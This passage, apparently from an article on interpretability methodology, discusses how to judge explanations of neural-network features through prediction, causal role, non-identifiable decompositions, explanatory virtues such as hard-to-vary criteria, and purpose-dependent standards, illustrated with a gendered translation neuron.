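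They show why with a model that translates English into Spanish, which requires "the doctor" to be masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron makes the translation masculine. The labels "doctor" and "male" predict its firing equally well. The model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, if "doctor" is the right label, but the neuron is just passing on the person's gender if "male" is right.

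Someone who defends prediction as the standard can blame the test inputs, since sentences about female doctors and male nurses would settle the question. But someone has to think of including those sentences. Even a label that predicts well on every input might not describe anything the network uses, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

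### Causal role

Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a region of a certain geometric kind in a network's internal space, and treat its readability as a separate question. This is attractive because if a network makes dangerous decisions using something nobody can name, a standard based on readability would discard the component that matters most.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of causal question, using the example of a model refusing harmful requests. Observation can show that activations in some layer predict refusal. An intervention can show that changing those activations makes the model refuse more often on the prompts tested, but not that this is the mechanism behind refusal, or that it would work against a new kind of attack. The most demanding question is counterfactual, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered.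 Joshi and colleagues say that researchers often have evidence for one kind of claim but make a stronger one.

Under the causal standard, researchers show that a network carries out an algorithm by mapping the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps and checking that interventions on the two have matching effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm, so passing the test would be no evidence that the network carries out that algorithm. Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps, which works if networks store information linearly. The causal standard therefore still requires somebody to judge which maps to allow.

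Freiesleben combines firing and causal role in a definition. Part of a model represents a concept if

1. the part activates when the model receives instances of the concept, and
2. removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network fails at addition problems it could solve before. Ronge and colleagues applied this standard to SAE features. They took it to mean that a feature is human-interpretable only if it fires reliably on a human concept and manipulating it changes the same concept in the output.

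This definition correctly excludes a label that describes what activates a component but not the component's effect. Taken literally, though, it is too broad, because a component that is active on every input and that the network can't function without would count as representing addition. The definition should also require that the component be mostly inactive on other inputs, or that removing it do little damage to other tasks. Freiesleben concluded that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, but that the evidence that they can be found in single neurons was very weak.

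### Two decompositions that fit equally well

Sometimes no test of prediction or causal role can distinguish between explanations. Suppose a network receives pictures of red or blue circles and squares. Its internal state is always the sum of a direction for the color and a direction for the shape. The four possible directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. One decomposition has the features "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and two are active for each picture. Another has "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square", and only one is active for each picture.

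Both decompositions rebuild every state exactly, so the rest of the network behaves the same with either reconstruction. All eight labels have perfect specificity and sensitivity. Turning a red circle blue inside the network doesn't distinguish the decompositions either. One swaps "red" for "blue" and the other swaps "red circle" for "blue circle", but the state changes in exactly the same way.

An autoencoder's sparsity penalty would be lower for the combined features, because their activations add up to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, compared with 2 for the separate ones. But that difference comes from the autoencoder's objective and is not evidence about the network. The network's response to a red triangle might be more informative. If the network treats it like other red things, separate features describe this more naturally. Without such evidence, the judge has to choose between the combined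 and separate features.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data can't single out one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits inside it that each gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network. A circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two algorithms for the task and found 159 ways to locate them in the network, all of which passed every intervention test.

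Many of these explanations presumably overlap, since two circuits that differ by one spare neuron count separately. Still, both algorithms fit, and they can't both be the one the network uses. The problem grew with network size and shrank when the network was trained on up to four tasks at once. Large language models learn many more tasks, so the results for tiny networks may not apply to them, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears.

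In their May 2026 position paper, Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state the assumptions that lead them to one explanation over others. Researchers should say whether their claim is causal, how the evidence is supposed to establish it, and what has to be true for that to work. They should also test at least one of these assumptions and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For an autoencoder, one assumption is that its dictionary matches the network's own units, which the pictures of circles and squares leave open. Economists already work this way, and though they still disagree, readers can see which assumption to dispute.

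Lin and Liu report that two people coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of them. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen such a section in the body of a paper.

### Choosing by explanatory virtues

If several explanations fit the evidence, one could prefer the better explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a real case in which two teams published apparently valid explanations of the same model, with mechanisms that contradict each other. They collect criteria for such choices from the philosophy of science and give the most weight to three of them: simplicity, success on data that the explanation's author hadn't seen, and being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

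$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Suppose that adding "and football results" to the label "days of the week" costs 20 bits of complexity. With 1,000 inputs, the addition pays for itself if it improves the predictions by an average of just 0.02 bits per input. The criterion therefore tolerates long lists of exceptions when data are plentiful, as long as the exceptions are real.

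By these criteria, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find autoencoders prone to ad hoc fixes, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features. They favor compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. A good explanation guarantees high accuracy with little computation. This test is demanding and doesn't depend on a rater's taste, but in 2025 nobody knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

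The criteria can conflict, and even simplicity can be measured in several ways. If pictures each show one of ten shapes in one of ten colors, separate features for color and shape need a dictionary of 20 entries. Features that combine the two need 100, but they explain each picture with one active feature instead of two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that choosing the right measure of simplicity is an open question.

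### What the explanation is for

The remaining answer is that the standard depends on the use. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish six research orientations with different goals. For example, "pragmatic" researchers want to improve results on safety tasks, while "ambitious" ones want a complete account of the mechanism, so it would be odd to hold both to the same standard. Méloux and colleagues point out that many valid explanations are not a problem for someone who only needs to predict or control a network.

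Whether a label for the translation neuron is good enough depends on what it will be used for. An engineer who wants to predict the Spanish article in text like the training data can use "doctor" or "male" equally well. An auditor looking for gender bias can't accept either label until somebody has tested the neuron on female doctors and male nurses. A scientist would also want to know how the neuron gets its information and whether other neurons do the same job.

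Critics can object that the pragmatic approach makes success too easy, because researchers can pick whichever purpose their results happen to serve. Naming the purpose and the standard for success in advance would prevent that. Joshi and colleagues raise a different problem, that an explanation may work on the cases someone tried and fail elsewhere. They want researchers who use the pragmatic approach to state the conditions under which their success should carry over, though they don't reject the approach itself. The engineer's label, for instance, is safe only as long as the texts to be translated link doctors with men as the training data did.
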